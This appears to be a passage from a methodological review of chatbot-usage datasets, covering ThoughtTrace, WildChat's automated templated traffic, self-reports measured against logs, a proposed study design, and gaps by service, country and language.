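A rating shows whether a user liked an answer, but rarely why. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to write down their thoughts while they chatted. The dataset presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has 1,058 users, 2,206 conversations and 10,556 annotations. The May 2026 preprint, the source of the other figures here, had slightly fewer conversations and annotations.

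Participants came from Prolific. After a tutorial and a short quiz, they thought of two daily tasks they wanted help with and spent up to ten minutes on each. They could use a button under each of their messages to add a reason, and a button under each reply to add a reaction. The chatbot did not receive these notes. The researchers assigned each participant one of 20 models without saying which.

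In one example, a user asks how to prepare for a trip. According to the private note, the user is an inexperienced international traveller and feels anxious. The chatbot replies with a standard checklist, which the user finds too generic because it ignores the conference they will attend. But the user's next message only asks for a more structured list, so a reader of the transcript would see no complaint.

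Jin and colleagues found that users mostly continued with the same task whether their reaction was positive or negative. A log that shows a user continuing is therefore weak evidence that the last answer satisfied them. The annotations also helped a model predict what users would do next, with a relative improvement of 41.7%.

Participants would not have had these conversations without the study, although Jin and colleagues call them "real-world". They picked their own tasks, so the chats are more natural than ones written to a researcher's script. But the tutorial's example task was planning a trip, and travel became one of the most common subjects, at 9.0%. In the WildChat conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) classified, travel made up only 0.6% among the least active users. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different categories and ThoughtTrace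 allowed several for each conversation. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that some participants borrowed the example.

The median ThoughtTrace conversation has "8 turns" against 2 in WildChat, but Jin and colleagues count each message as a turn. If a turn is a user message and its reply, as is usual, the medians are four and one. ThoughtTrace participants also had a ten-minute timer on the screen and may have kept chatting to fill the time.

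### Programs among WildChat's users

Hicke and Tomlinson found that much of WildChat's later release, which has about 3.2 million public conversations, did not look like people chatting. WildChat's makers could not have seen this problem in the first release. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if its first 500 characters were identical to those of at least 100 conversations in the dataset. The 774 templates accounted for 39% of all conversations, and the ten most common made up more than 15%.

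The most frequent template appears 200,698 times and accounts for more conversations than all of ShareChat. It is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Other templates are for sorting job advertisements, translating recipes into French or writing film descriptions in Russian. Somebody apparently connected a program to the free service and sent it thousands of requests. The second most common template is a request for Midjourney prompts, which probably explains much of the cluster that *WildVis* displays.

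This also complicates consent. The person who set up Zexy may have accepted WildChat's terms, but the other players presumably never saw them. If the program passed on their messages, those messages are now in a public dataset.

Most of this traffic came in bursts after September 2024, and it seems to have changed even the basic statistics. *ShareChat* reports that the average user prompt grew from 296 tokens in the first release to 1,993 in the later one, while the average conversation fell from 2.5 turns to 1.6. Long templates sent as single-turn conversations would have both effects.

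Hicke and Tomlinson first removed IP addresses with more than 161 conversations and those that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, which suggests a shared network. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. This was not enough because the bursts also involved huge numbers of new addresses, so they then used only conversations from before September 2024. In a separate check, deleting the templated conversations from the full dataset reduced the bursts by more than half but still left an implausible number of users.

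The cut-off is simple and probably removes most of the programs, but it also discards eleven months of genuine use and every conversation with the newest models, including o1. The limit of 161 conversations may also exclude some real enthusiasts, such as the person writing about Meredith Lexington.

Hicke and Tomlinson then compared the remaining WildChat users with about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, from April to September 2024. They grouped the Copilot users by number of active days and measured how much each group's mix of conversations differed from WildChat's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero means identical).

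| Compared with WildChat | Difference in intents | Difference in subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot users active on 1–10 days | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Copilot users active on 26 or more days | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat's shares of programming and creative writing are closer to those of heavy Copilot users than of light ones. Even among WildChat's least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among the least active Copilot users. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents power users.

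That conclusion is about what people do and doesn't mean that most WildChat users come back often. After the first filter, each address had only 1.4 conversations on average. Many of these people may be heavy users of chatbots in general who tried WildChat once, but some may look like one-time visitors only because their address changed.

Copilot is not a neutral standard either, because people who open a chatbot inside a search engine naturally look things up, and a few just type the name of a website they want to visit. Part of the difference therefore comes from the product. The templates are much stronger evidence of a problem, since 200,698 conversations begin with the same 500 characters and no comparison group is needed to see this.

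### Whether recording changes behaviour

The Indiana team presents share links as a way to avoid observer bias, also called the Hawthorne effect. People who know that researchers will read their chats may write more politely or avoid embarrassing subjects. Users usually finish a conversation before they make a share link, so knowing that researchers will read it can't affect what they wrote.

The team's own figures do not support this argument, though it is plausible. If recording made people behave better, WildChat should contain less offensive material than ShareChat, but it contains about twice as much. This doesn't rule out the effect, because anonymity attracts people with something to hide and few people publish their worst chats.

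Another comparison suggests the opposite. Biswas and Lin found that people questioned or disputed answers they could check 30.3% of the time in ShareChat and 25.2% of the time in WildChat. WildChat users may have been more polite because they were being recorded. The difference may also arise because the two collections involve different models, or because people enjoy sharing chats in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake. Karnam and colleagues found that donated ChatGPT conversations are longer than recorded ones, but similar alternative explanations apply.

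In ThoughtTrace, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who have to explain their thoughts may adopt clearer goals or stronger preferences, because these are easier to describe. They therefore call the annotations "thoughts-as-reported". They cite established cognitive science research but did not measure the size of the effect in their own study. Measuring it would have required a group that chatted under the same conditions without writing down their thoughts.

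There is good reason to expect recording to have some effect, but very little evidence of its size. All the comparisons between datasets mix the effect of recording with differences in who takes part, what they use and which chats they release. A better test would follow the same people. Users of an extension such as ShareLM could also donate their ChatGPT export, which would show their conversations from before they installed the extension and while it was paused. Researchers could also obtain everyone's consent and then randomly vary how prominent the recording banner is, which would at least measure the effect of reminding people that they are being recorded.

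### The routes compared with pasted reports

People who paste in a conversation know that it is going to researchers, which many users of share links do not.

| Route | Who chooses the conversations | When the user agrees, and to what | What survives besides the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted reports, as in URS | The respondent, from past chats | After the conversation, to research and possible publication | Intent, satisfaction and background answers, but usually no dates |
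| ShareGPT | The user, one chat at a time | After the conversation, to a public page | Very little |
| ShareChat | The user, within what the Internet Archive has saved | After the conversation, to a link that others can open | Depends on the service: sources, reasoning traces, times or model version |
| WildChat | The site records everything, but users decide what to bring to it | Before the conversation, to collection and publication | Time, model, country, state, browser details and a coded IP address |
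| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The site records everything, but users come to test models | Before the conversation, through the site's terms | Model name and little about the user |
| ShareLM | The extension records by default, and the user can pause or delete | Before the conversation, with 24 hours to withdraw a chat | Time, page address, ratings and optional age, gender and country |
| ThoughtTrace | The participant picks two tasks for a timed session | Before the conversation, to a paid study | Time, model, reasons, reactions and background answers |

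## What users say about their use and what their logs show

The easiest way to learn how people use chatbots is to ask them rather than collect their conversations. URS collected both users' descriptions of their use and their conversations, and the two are not equally reliable.

To give a general account of their use, such as "I mostly use it for work", users have to recall months of conversations and add them up. Marta, the invented user from the first section, might say this in good faith because her work conversations were the long ones, although they made up only 30 of her 200 ChatGPT conversations.

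Labeling a single conversation relies less on memory. When URS respondents picked an intent from the list, they had the text in front of them and only had to remember what they had wanted. ThoughtTrace participants wrote down their reasons during the chat, so they didn't have to remember them later.

Memory affects which conversations people submit, though not the text they paste. They can only paste a chat that they remember or come across while scrolling, and they may skip one that makes them look lazy or foolish. Most of the available evidence is about people's general accounts of their use, but it can still suggest which conversations they would overlook or avoid if asked to submit five.

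### Phones and social media

Researchers were comparing self-reports with logs long before chatbots became popular. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies, most of them about phones and some about social media. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so self-reports accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use.

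A correlation doesn't show whether people report too much or too little. If everyone reported twice their true use, the correlation would be perfect. Parry and colleagues also made 49 comparisons between average reported use and average logged use. The reported average was within 5% of the logged average in only three. It was too high in 23 and too low in the other 23, so researchers can't fix self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Individuals were probably further off than these figures suggest, because some of their errors cancel out in an average.

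Logs contain errors too. Some tracking tools count an app running in the background as use, which would lower the correlation even if people remembered their use perfectly. Parry and colleagues still consider logs more reliable than self-reports. The results varied widely between studies, and the team could not explain why. It found no clear difference between phones and social media, or between questions about time and about the number of uses.

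These findings may not fully apply to chatbots. People struggle to recall things they do often and between other activities, and asking ChatGPT a quick question fits that description, as does glancing at a phone. But typing a question takes more thought than unlocking a screen, so people may remember it better. The older studies also measured how much people used a device or app, while researchers who collect conversations mostly want to know what people used a chatbot for.

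### How 52 people ranked their own uses

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people can describe what they use chatbots for. They focused on personal questions without a single correct answer, such as whether to leave a job. They call a request an "oracle" use if the person asks the AI to make the judgment or decision rather than help them reach their own. They defined one role of each kind for each of four tasks.

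| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: explain what a feeling or message means | Contextualizer: suggest several explanations |
| Judging what is right | Evaluator: give a verdict | Deliberator: set out the considerations |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: choose a course of action | Strategist: set out the options |
| Writing to other people | Ghost-writer: decide what to say and write it | Editor: improve the user's draft |

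Before uploading their histories, the 52 participants marked which of eight roles they had used AI in over the past six months and ranked those roles by frequency. The study's classifier then sorted their 140,834 messages into the eight roles or into none of them. About 22% fitted a role. Factual questions and requests for code did not, so the study doesn't show whether people know how often they use a chatbot for programming or looking things up.

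Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Participants tended to underrate the oracle roles and overrate the alternatives.

| Mismatch | Oracle roles | Alternative roles |
|---|---|---|
| Among the person's three most frequent roles in the logs, but ranked in the bottom three or left out by the person | 49% | 19% |
| Ranked in the top three by the person, but among the three least frequent in the logs | 12% | 40% |

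Across the whole group, Decision-maker came third in the self-reports and first in the logs. Deliberator came second in the self-reports and second to last in the logs. The question covered only six months, while some histories went back to December 2022. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers counted only messages from the past six months.

Cheng and colleagues warn that the participants and the classifier may have applied the roles differently, although the survey described each role in plain language. The survey's wording makes this a serious concern. Someone who asks about a medicine's side effects before deciding whether to take it could reasonably tick Deliberator, described as "Help me get more information to make a judgment", but the classifier would probably treat the message as a factual question and give it no role. The researchers count a request to plan the user's evening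 as a Decision-maker request, but the user might choose Strategist, whose survey description mentions "next steps". In both examples, people would seem to exaggerate their independence even if they remembered everything correctly.

The description for Ghost-writer probably had the opposite effect. It covered any text that AI had written for the participant, while the classifier excluded impersonal business writing and fiction, so participants had good reason to rank this oracle role higher than the classifier did. The difference grew when the researchers left out both writing roles. Participants then ranked frequent oracle roles low or omitted them 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the alternatives.

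The classifier also made mistakes. Of 30 test messages that it labelled Interpreter, one human annotator agreed with 9 and the other with 14, so some participants who left Interpreter off their list may have been right. The survey questions were about "AI" in general, but participants uploaded a history from ChatGPT or Claude, so a person could have been describing conversations with another service.

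After the ranking, participants saw a report on their use with examples from their own chats. 92% agreed that it was accurate, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise in their comments. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" This partly supports the view that people had underestimated their oracle use. But participants could not check thousands of labels from memory, and the report had just shown them how the researchers defined the roles.

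The study is good evidence that people can't reliably rank their uses in a researcher's categories, but weaker evidence that they flatter themselves, because the wording and the classifier could have produced part of the pattern. It also can't show whether people fail to notice a habit or prefer not to admit it. One participant said they just type whatever comes to mind, while another felt "a little gross" on seeing how often they had asked the AI what to do. Either person might leave such requests out when pasting in conversations for a collection.

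### Typical prompts in a survey and in donated histories

In the Delft thesis, Voncken made a second, much smaller comparison between the answers of 24 survey respondents and the ChatGPT histories of the 24 donors. To protect the donors, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their file. Any difference could therefore come from having different people in the two groups, as well as from mistakes in the answers.

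The number of ChatGPT sessions on a typical day and the length of a session were about the same in both groups, but survey respondents reported around 2.5 more sessions per week, with a confidence interval from zero to four.

This is compatible with the weak correlation that Parry and colleagues found. If three people have 2, 5 and 10 sessions per week but report 10, 2 and 5, the reported and actual figures match perfectly for the group, even though all three people are wrong. Voncken's comparison could show whether survey answers describe a group reasonably well, but not whether the people who report heavy use are the heavy users.

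The groups differed much more in how they wrote to ChatGPT. "A short paragraph" was 54 percentage points more common as the typical prompt among survey respondents than among donors, a difference of 13 people out of 24. "One short sentence" was 42 points more common in the logs. The median donor used ChatGPT for four kinds of task, while the median respondent reported two. Coding and translation in particular were much more common in the logs.

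Part of the difference in prompt length may come from how Voncken measured it. For each donor, Voncken took the median length of all their prompts and counted anything up to 20 words as one short sentence. The prompts included follow-ups such as "make it shorter", and a long conversation may contain many of these. A respondent who thinks of a typical prompt probably has an opening request in mind, so their survey answer could be correct and still differ from the median in their log.

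The number of tasks has a similar problem. Respondents chose the tasks they "usually" used ChatGPT for, whereas a task counted in the logs if it made up at least five prompts and 10% of the donor's total over their entire history. Voncken's software also made many mistakes in sorting the prompts. On 100 test prompts, its F1 score, which combines missed and wrong labels into a figure between 0 and 1, was 0.63. Only 23% of the prompts it labelled as brainstorming or fun belonged there. Enough such errors can push a task over the threshold for someone who never does it, so the true difference is probably smaller than the gap between two tasks and four.

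Voncken suggests that people remember their longer, more elaborate prompts and forget quick checks and corrections. This is plausible, but the thesis has 24 people in each group and no links between them, so it is better treated as a reason to run a larger study than as proof.

### What pasted collections probably miss

These studies suggest that collections such as URS contain too few routine, unnoticed and embarrassing conversations. That is an inference, because none of the studies compared the conversations people pasted with the ones they left out.

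The best evidence on unnoticed use comes from an experiment with very small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI, and had a second group do the tasks with an optional chatbot. On the easier tasks, the first group chose AI 20% of the time, while the second used it 38% of the time. For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of only 2.3% of the first group said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group used it.

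The first group stated a preference rather than recalling past use, and being offered the chatbot may have encouraged people in the second group to use it. But people who do not expect to ask a chatbot to add two numbers may also not think of such a request when asked on a form for "real cases". Or they may remember it and decide it is too trivial to submit.

People may leave out other conversations to avoid being judged. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants treated others worse the more those others had used a language model. The effect was stronger when participants could observe the use than when the other person reported it. Participants also treated people who said they had not used a model worse than people they could see had not used one, which suggests that they did not fully believe the self-reports. The experiment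 shows that people can have a reason to play down their use even when the content is harmless, although it did not study sharing chats with researchers, who usually promise anonymity.

Embarrassment doesn't always stop people from sharing their logs, though. The participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, who felt that chatbots had harmed them, uploaded conversations that included declarations of love to a chatbot and sexual role-play. The upload was optional, like every question on the form, and some participants had already shared their logs with journalists. People with a reason to tell their story may share chats they wouldn't mention in a general questionnaire.

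It is harder to predict whether short conversations will be over- or under-represented. People probably remember long, elaborate conversations better, as the Delft thesis suggests, but the fixed fee and time limit in URS encouraged respondents to submit ones that were quick to copy. The questions in URS look more like the prompts in Voncken's logs than the paragraphs that Voncken's respondents described. The time limit may have outweighed the effect of memory, or people may describe their prompts as longer than they are. Memory and the time limit could also both have had an effect, if respondents chose memorable conversations that happened to be short.

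Even a moderate preference can change a collection considerably. Suppose that 70% of a person's conversations are routine and each routine one is a quarter as likely to be chosen as any other. Routine conversations would then make up only about 37% of what the person submits:

0.70 × 0.25 / (0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30) ≈ 0.37.

### A test that would compare the choices with the full history

Researchers could measure this preference by asking people to choose some conversations and then comparing the choices with their full export. None of the studies described so far did so. It could work like this:

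1. Participants receive a questionnaire like the one for URS. They describe their use of ChatGPT in general and then paste five past conversations from it.
2. The researchers invite them to donate their complete ChatGPT history, with separate consent and payment.
3. Software finds the five choices in the export. It labels every conversation by length, subject, sensitivity and purpose, without using the information about which ones the person chose.
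4. The researchers compare each person's choices with the rest of that person's history and average the results across people, so that heavy users don't dominate.

Comparing people with themselves removes the problem in Voncken's design, where the two groups could differ for other reasons. If p is the share of some kind of conversation in the history and q is its share among the choices, the strength of the preference is

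s = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)].

A value of 1 means that people chose this kind of conversation as often as they would by chance. In the example above, s is 0.25.

People who know they will also be asked for their whole history have less reason to hide anything when they choose five chats to share. The researchers could tell a random half of participants about this second request at the start and the rest only after they have pasted their five chats. If similar people in both halves go on to donate their histories, the difference between the two halves' choices would show how much people hold back when they expect to share only a few conversations. The researchers could also vary the instructions at random. If "your last five conversations" produced choices closer to the full history than "five real cases" did, future questionnaires could use the first wording.

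The same participants could label a random sample of their own messages, using the definitions given to the classifier. Cheng and colleagues similarly propose that people label some of their own data with their goals and the outcomes. If participants agreed with the classifier about individual messages but still ranked their uses wrongly, misunderstanding the categories would no longer be a good explanation for the error.

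Some people have too few conversations for their choices to show much of a preference. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete histories from 1,252 people, with a median of 60 conversations each, but a quarter of the participants had 15 or fewer. Someone who chose five conversations out of 15 would be choosing a third of their history. The researchers could ask people with short histories for only one or two conversations.

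With 200 donors making five choices each, the study would have 1,000 choices. For a kind of conversation that makes up 20% of the histories, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points if every choice were independent. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the real margin would be larger, but a drop from 20% to 12% should still be clear. With 24 donors, the margin would be at least 7 points. If about a quarter of people agree to donate, as in earlier studies, the researchers would need to invite around 800 to get 200 donors.

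The test's main weakness is that it only covers people willing to share their full history. Those with the most to hide would probably paste five harmless chats and then refuse to share the rest, and donors could delete conversations before exporting them. The study would therefore probably underestimate how often people withhold embarrassing conversations. It should better estimate how often they leave out routine ones, such as a request to add two numbers, since they have little reason to delete these or refuse to donate because of them.

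## Coverage of services, countries, languages and topics

Comparing people's five chosen conversations with their full ChatGPT history would show which conversations they leave out. The comparison would not cover people who use another service, live in a country where nobody recruited, or write in a language the form did not offer.

### Fifteen services, mostly ChatGPT

URS respondents named 15 services, but ChatGPT accounts for 81% of the English reports that name a service and 82% of the Chinese ones. A dash in the table means that the service is outside the top five for that language and its reports are counted under "All others".

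| Service | English reports | Chinese reports |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 809 | 818 |
| New Bing | 41 | 41 |
| Character.AI | 14 | 6 |
| Bard/Gemini | 69 | – |
| ChatGLM | 7 | – |
| ERNIE Bot | – | 61 |
| Baichuan | – | 7 |
| Claude, Mistral, Qwen | – | 6 each |
| All others | 53 | 43 |
| Total | 993 | 994 |

These totals do not match the dataset, which has only 1,846 cases. The 43 remaining Chinese reports are also too many for the seven services left on a list of 15, which can have at most five each, or 35 in total. That row may include answers such as "other". The proportions are probably about right, but the exact counts are doubtful.

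Most of the services have too few reports for anyone to judge them. If 70% of the reports on a service came from satisfied users, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for ChatGPT, with 818 Chinese reports, about 11 for ERNIE Bot, with 61, and 34 for Baichuan, with seven, which is too wide to be useful. Dividing ERNIE Bot's reports among six intents would leave around ten for each. The real margins are wider because several reports can come from one person. To get 100 Baichuan reports from the same mix of respondents, the researchers would need about 14,000 Chinese reports in all, so it would take much less work to seek out Baichuan users directly.

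Wang and colleagues did not select cases by service, so they suggest that the long tail may reflect how people divide their use among services. This is hard to believe for the Chinese reports, which name ChatGPT slightly more often than the English ones do even though OpenAI does not offer it in China. The respondents may have lived abroad or used a VPN, and in either case their reports would be poor evidence of what people in China use.

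Collections of share links are also concentrated on a few services. ChatGPT supplied 72% of the conversations in *ShareChat*. The newer *sharetrawl* covers nine services, but 47% of its conversations come from ChatGPT and about a third from Grok, leaving around a fifth for the other seven. Grok's share probably reflects how easy its links were to find, after search engines indexed hundreds of thousands of them, more than how many people use it. The two collections overlap, because 31% of *sharetrawl*'s links came from *ShareChat*'s list.

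The source that covers the most models contains no conversation text. OpenRouter forwards requests from people and apps to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, and *State of AI* (2026) analyses its records of times, models and amounts of text. The paper calls the platform a "representative lens" on how people use language models, but acknowledges that prices and the choice of models affect usage there. I find "representative" too strong, because requests made in the ChatGPT app don't go through OpenRouter, and people who do use OpenRouter have usually made a deliberate effort to choose between models.

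### Assistants inside other products

Many people use language models without opening a chatbot, for example by reading a summary above their search results, asking the assistant in WhatsApp, or pressing a button in their email program. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that their data excludes people who use AI mainly in these ways or through Gemini. They chose ChatGPT because its export gives a complete history with dates, so which service gets studied depends partly on what is convenient for researchers.

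A questionnaire could cover these assistants, but only if respondents think of them. If it asks which "large language model" they used, they may not count the box at the top of a search page. They may also have no saved conversation to copy.

Employers usually control the records of assistants used at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of the chat assistant in Microsoft 365, sampled about 52,000 conversations from banks, manufacturers and consulting firms over one week in February 2025. Software analysed the conversations in an "eyes-off" environment, so the researchers could not read the originals. The sample came from 5 to 11 companies in each industry, all of which already used the assistant heavily. The study can therefore show how heavy adopters use the assistant, but not what happens in firms that bought licences and hardly use them.

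Coding agent sessions would not fit a template with one question and one answer, because a single sentence from the user may set off hundreds of actions, such as reading files, changing them and running tests. Agents such as Claude Code keep session records on the user's computer, so in principle people could contribute them without waiting for an export. But those records may contain an employer's source code or passwords, and software that removes names and email addresses would not detect a trade secret.

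Leaving out agents can make programming look less common than it is. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% of consumer ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. These figures come from OpenAI's Signals data, which exclude its coding agent, Codex, and some of the missing requests have presumably moved to agents. The share can also fall while the number of requests rises, if other uses grow faster.

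### ChatGPT in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

The donated histories described so far came mostly from Europe and the United States. In September 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella published a study of 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in four other countries. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they recruited donors through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Donors gave their age and gender and received at least the local minimum wage for the time an upload was expected to take.

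| Country | Donors | Conversations | Median per donor | Women | Mean age | Personal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 88,958 | 51 | 22.8% | 27.8 | 61.5% |
| Nigeria | 243 | 44,114 | 91 | 46.9% | 31.0 | 55.0% |
| Brazil | 246 | 40,067 | 62 | 55.3% | 33.3 | 63.7% |
| Pakistan | 206 | 29,451 | 55 | 24.3% | 27.1 | 55.4% |

The researchers had a model classify each conversation as work, coursework or personal use, using a prompt that Anthropic had published for its own studies. Personal use made up 55 to 64% of conversations in every country. Overall, 20.8% of conversations were for work and 19.6% for coursework. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched for 88% of them. The model's most common mistake was labelling a personal conversation as work, so the true personal share may be slightly higher.

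Recruitment affects these figures. People who do small paid tasks online are less likely to have an office job, and many of the donors were students. Work accounted for 18.5% of the Indian conversations, compared with the 27% OpenAI reported worldwide, but an office worker in Mumbai might use ChatGPT differently from a Clickworker donor. The finding that most conversations were personal is more reliable. It held in every age group, so the large number of students can't fully explain it.

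Comparisons between the countries are weaker. The Pakistani donors were three-quarters men, with an average age of 27, while the Brazilian donors were mostly women, with an average age of 33. If Brazilians ask more about health, the reason may be the country or the mix of people who signed up. Within countries, the study found only four differences by age or gender that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

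### Local uses and global categories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified the topics in two ways. They first used OpenAI's list of 24 categories, in which practical guidance made up 28.8%, seeking information 22.0%, writing 21.5% and technical help 8.5%. Then they used software to find the topics. It turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar conversations into 500 small clusters per country, and merged these into 36 to 53 larger ones. Language models wrote and checked the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

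The clusters varied much more by country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, at 7.2%, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Ways to earn money online made up 5.7% in India and 5.9% in Pakistan, although recruiting people through paid online tasks probably overrepresents those who ask about this. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil and were not among the 15 largest clusters anywhere else.

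The researchers write that several of these uses have no counterpart in OpenAI's categories. This is true of online earning and religion, but OpenAI's detailed list has labels for translation, health and personal reflection. These three are no longer visible separately when OpenAI combines its labels into seven broad topics. Rijo explains that translation becomes part of writing, and health becomes part of practical guidance. Publishing the detailed labels for each country would show some of these local uses, but not which languages people translate between.

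Clustering can also obscure topics. Religion appears as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but one of the Brazilian conversations that the researchers describe is about a verse of scripture and the user's religious duties. The software assigned themes by looking for keywords in the cluster labels, so a theme can be missing from a country because no cluster there was large or distinct enough to get that label. The number of clusters also differed between countries, with 36 for Brazil and 50 for India. Having fewer clusters makes each one larger on average, which may affect the comparison between Brazil's 9.2% for health and India's 8.0%.

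### Languages

The URS questionnaire came in English and Mandarin Chinese, which Wang and colleagues chose as the two most widely spoken languages. Its respondents lived in 23 countries, so many probably spoke another language at home. Collecting from so many countries brought local topics into the dataset, but it didn't add the languages spoken there. For example, a Brazilian on Prolific who uses ChatGPT in Portuguese could answer the questions in English, but the dataset has no Portuguese cases.

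Larger collections contain many languages in very unequal amounts. In *ShareChat*, every language other than English and Japanese makes up less than 3% of the conversations, or fewer than 4,300 across five services. The first WildChat release is more balanced, with English making up 46% of its 1,039,785 conversations. Researchers often discard the non-English conversations, however. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* began by keeping only WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, and Gupta and colleagues also studied only English ones. This is understandable if a team can't read the other languages, but its conclusions about "WildChat users" may then describe less than half of the collection.

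A collection aimed at one language can cover it without English taking up most of the data. AlignBench has 683 Chinese questions from the logs of ChatGLM. The French government's compar:IA invites people to put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, and it publishes the resulting French conversations. Like visitors to Chatbot Arena, though, its users come partly to compare models, so their questions may not reflect ordinary use.

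Many people mix languages. An Indian user might type "Mera laptop bahut slow ho gaya hai, kaise theek karu?" (an invented example), meaning "My laptop has become very slow, how do I fix it?" The words "laptop" and "slow" are English, and the rest is Hindi in Latin letters. Software that looks for Hindi script would miss this prompt, and an English filter might keep it or throw it out. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found their language detector so unreliable on such text that they recorded only whether text from India, Nigeria and Pakistan was in English and whether text from Brazil was in Portuguese.

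They used that label to compare different kinds of conversation. In India, 88.6% of conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which people expressed feelings or reflections. The other three countries had smaller gaps in the same direction. Most of the difference came from the subjects people discussed, since the typical gap within a single subject was only 0.8 percentage points. Some subjects had much larger gaps. In Nigeria, greetings and small talk were in English 50.6% of the time when people were expressing themselves and 90.2% otherwise. But language detectors struggle with very short messages, so some of the greetings counted as non-English may have been in English.

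The "expressing" label is itself shaky. It covered about a fifth of conversations by the end of the study, but when the researchers checked a sample, only 35% of the conversations with this label deserved it, and the classifier found 78% of those that did. If those rates hold generally, a measured 20% corresponds to about 9%:

0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 0.09.

An English-only collection would still miss a noticeable part of how these donors talk about personal matters. Most of the donors were proficient in English, so such a collection would probably miss more among people who rarely write in English.

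Translating English prompts is a cheap way to fill the gap and works well for checking whether a model answers the same question equally well in two languages. But the translated questions are still the ones that English speakers asked. URS contains a Chinese question about the lunar date of Major Snow, one of the 24 periods of the traditional solar calendar, and a request for Cantonese songs that are easy to cover. Translated English prompts are unlikely to include either. Translation also tidies up the language, so the prompt about the slow laptop would probably come out in standard Hindi. Translating English prompts into Urdu also wouldn't show a team that the Pakistani donors wanted help with translation most.

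### Topics in public logs and on ChatGPT

Outside researchers can compare the topics of public conversations with the companies' own figures. To find out how often people ask for step-by-step instructions, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, took the shares of 23 types of request that OpenAI published in 2025 and applied the same definitions to LMSYS-Chat-1M and the later WildChat release. These are some of the types with the largest differences, and a few others.

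| Type of request | ChatGPT | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Editing or critiquing a text | 10.6% | 13.2% | 6.5% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Creating an image | 4.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
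| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Writing fiction | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Questions about the model | 0.4% | 1.1% | 4.7% |

Across all 23 types, about 32% of the conversations in either public collection would have to change type to match ChatGPT's mix. The two collections also differ from each other by about 26%, so pooling them would not reproduce that mix. Health is the most worrying gap for safety testing of answers. A random thousand WildChat conversations would include about 11 on health and self-care, compared with 57 in a thousand ChatGPT requests.

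Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to both collections coming from open public sites rather than a finished product. This fits the many questions about the model on LMSYS's site, where people go to test models, but some of the gap has other causes.

The difference between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ChatGPT may be partly due to when the data were collected. LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from 2023, and what people ask ChatGPT has changed quickly. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together make up 18.1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 7.6% of the ChatGPT column, but they made up 13.5% of ChatGPT use in July 2024, according to the Signals figures. A comparison with ChatGPT in 2023 might therefore have shown a much smaller difference.

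Automated traffic also affects WildChat's topic shares. The chatbots replied in text, yet 6.1% of conversations are classified as creating an image. Many of these probably come from the second most common template in the dataset, a request for Midjourney prompts. The role-play template from the Blockman Go game may also have raised the share for "chitchat or games". Deleting toxic conversations from the public release must have removed a lot of erotic fiction, so the 6.0% share for fiction is probably too low.

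The units also differ, since OpenAI classifies messages while Chang and colleagues report shares of conversations. A tutoring session with 20 questions can count 20 times in OpenAI's figures but only once in theirs. If health and tutoring conversations are longer than average, counting messages would by itself raise their share in the ChatGPT column.

### OpenAI's figures as a yardstick

The Signals data cover far more people than any outside collection. Version 3.0, which OpenAI released in October 2026, classifies a million messages for each of the 27 months from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo examined all 24 files and found that writing had fallen from 34.1% to 21.4% of messages and that practical guidance had been the largest topic since March 2025. Requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%, and the share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. A dataset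 like URS, from February 2024, predates these changes.

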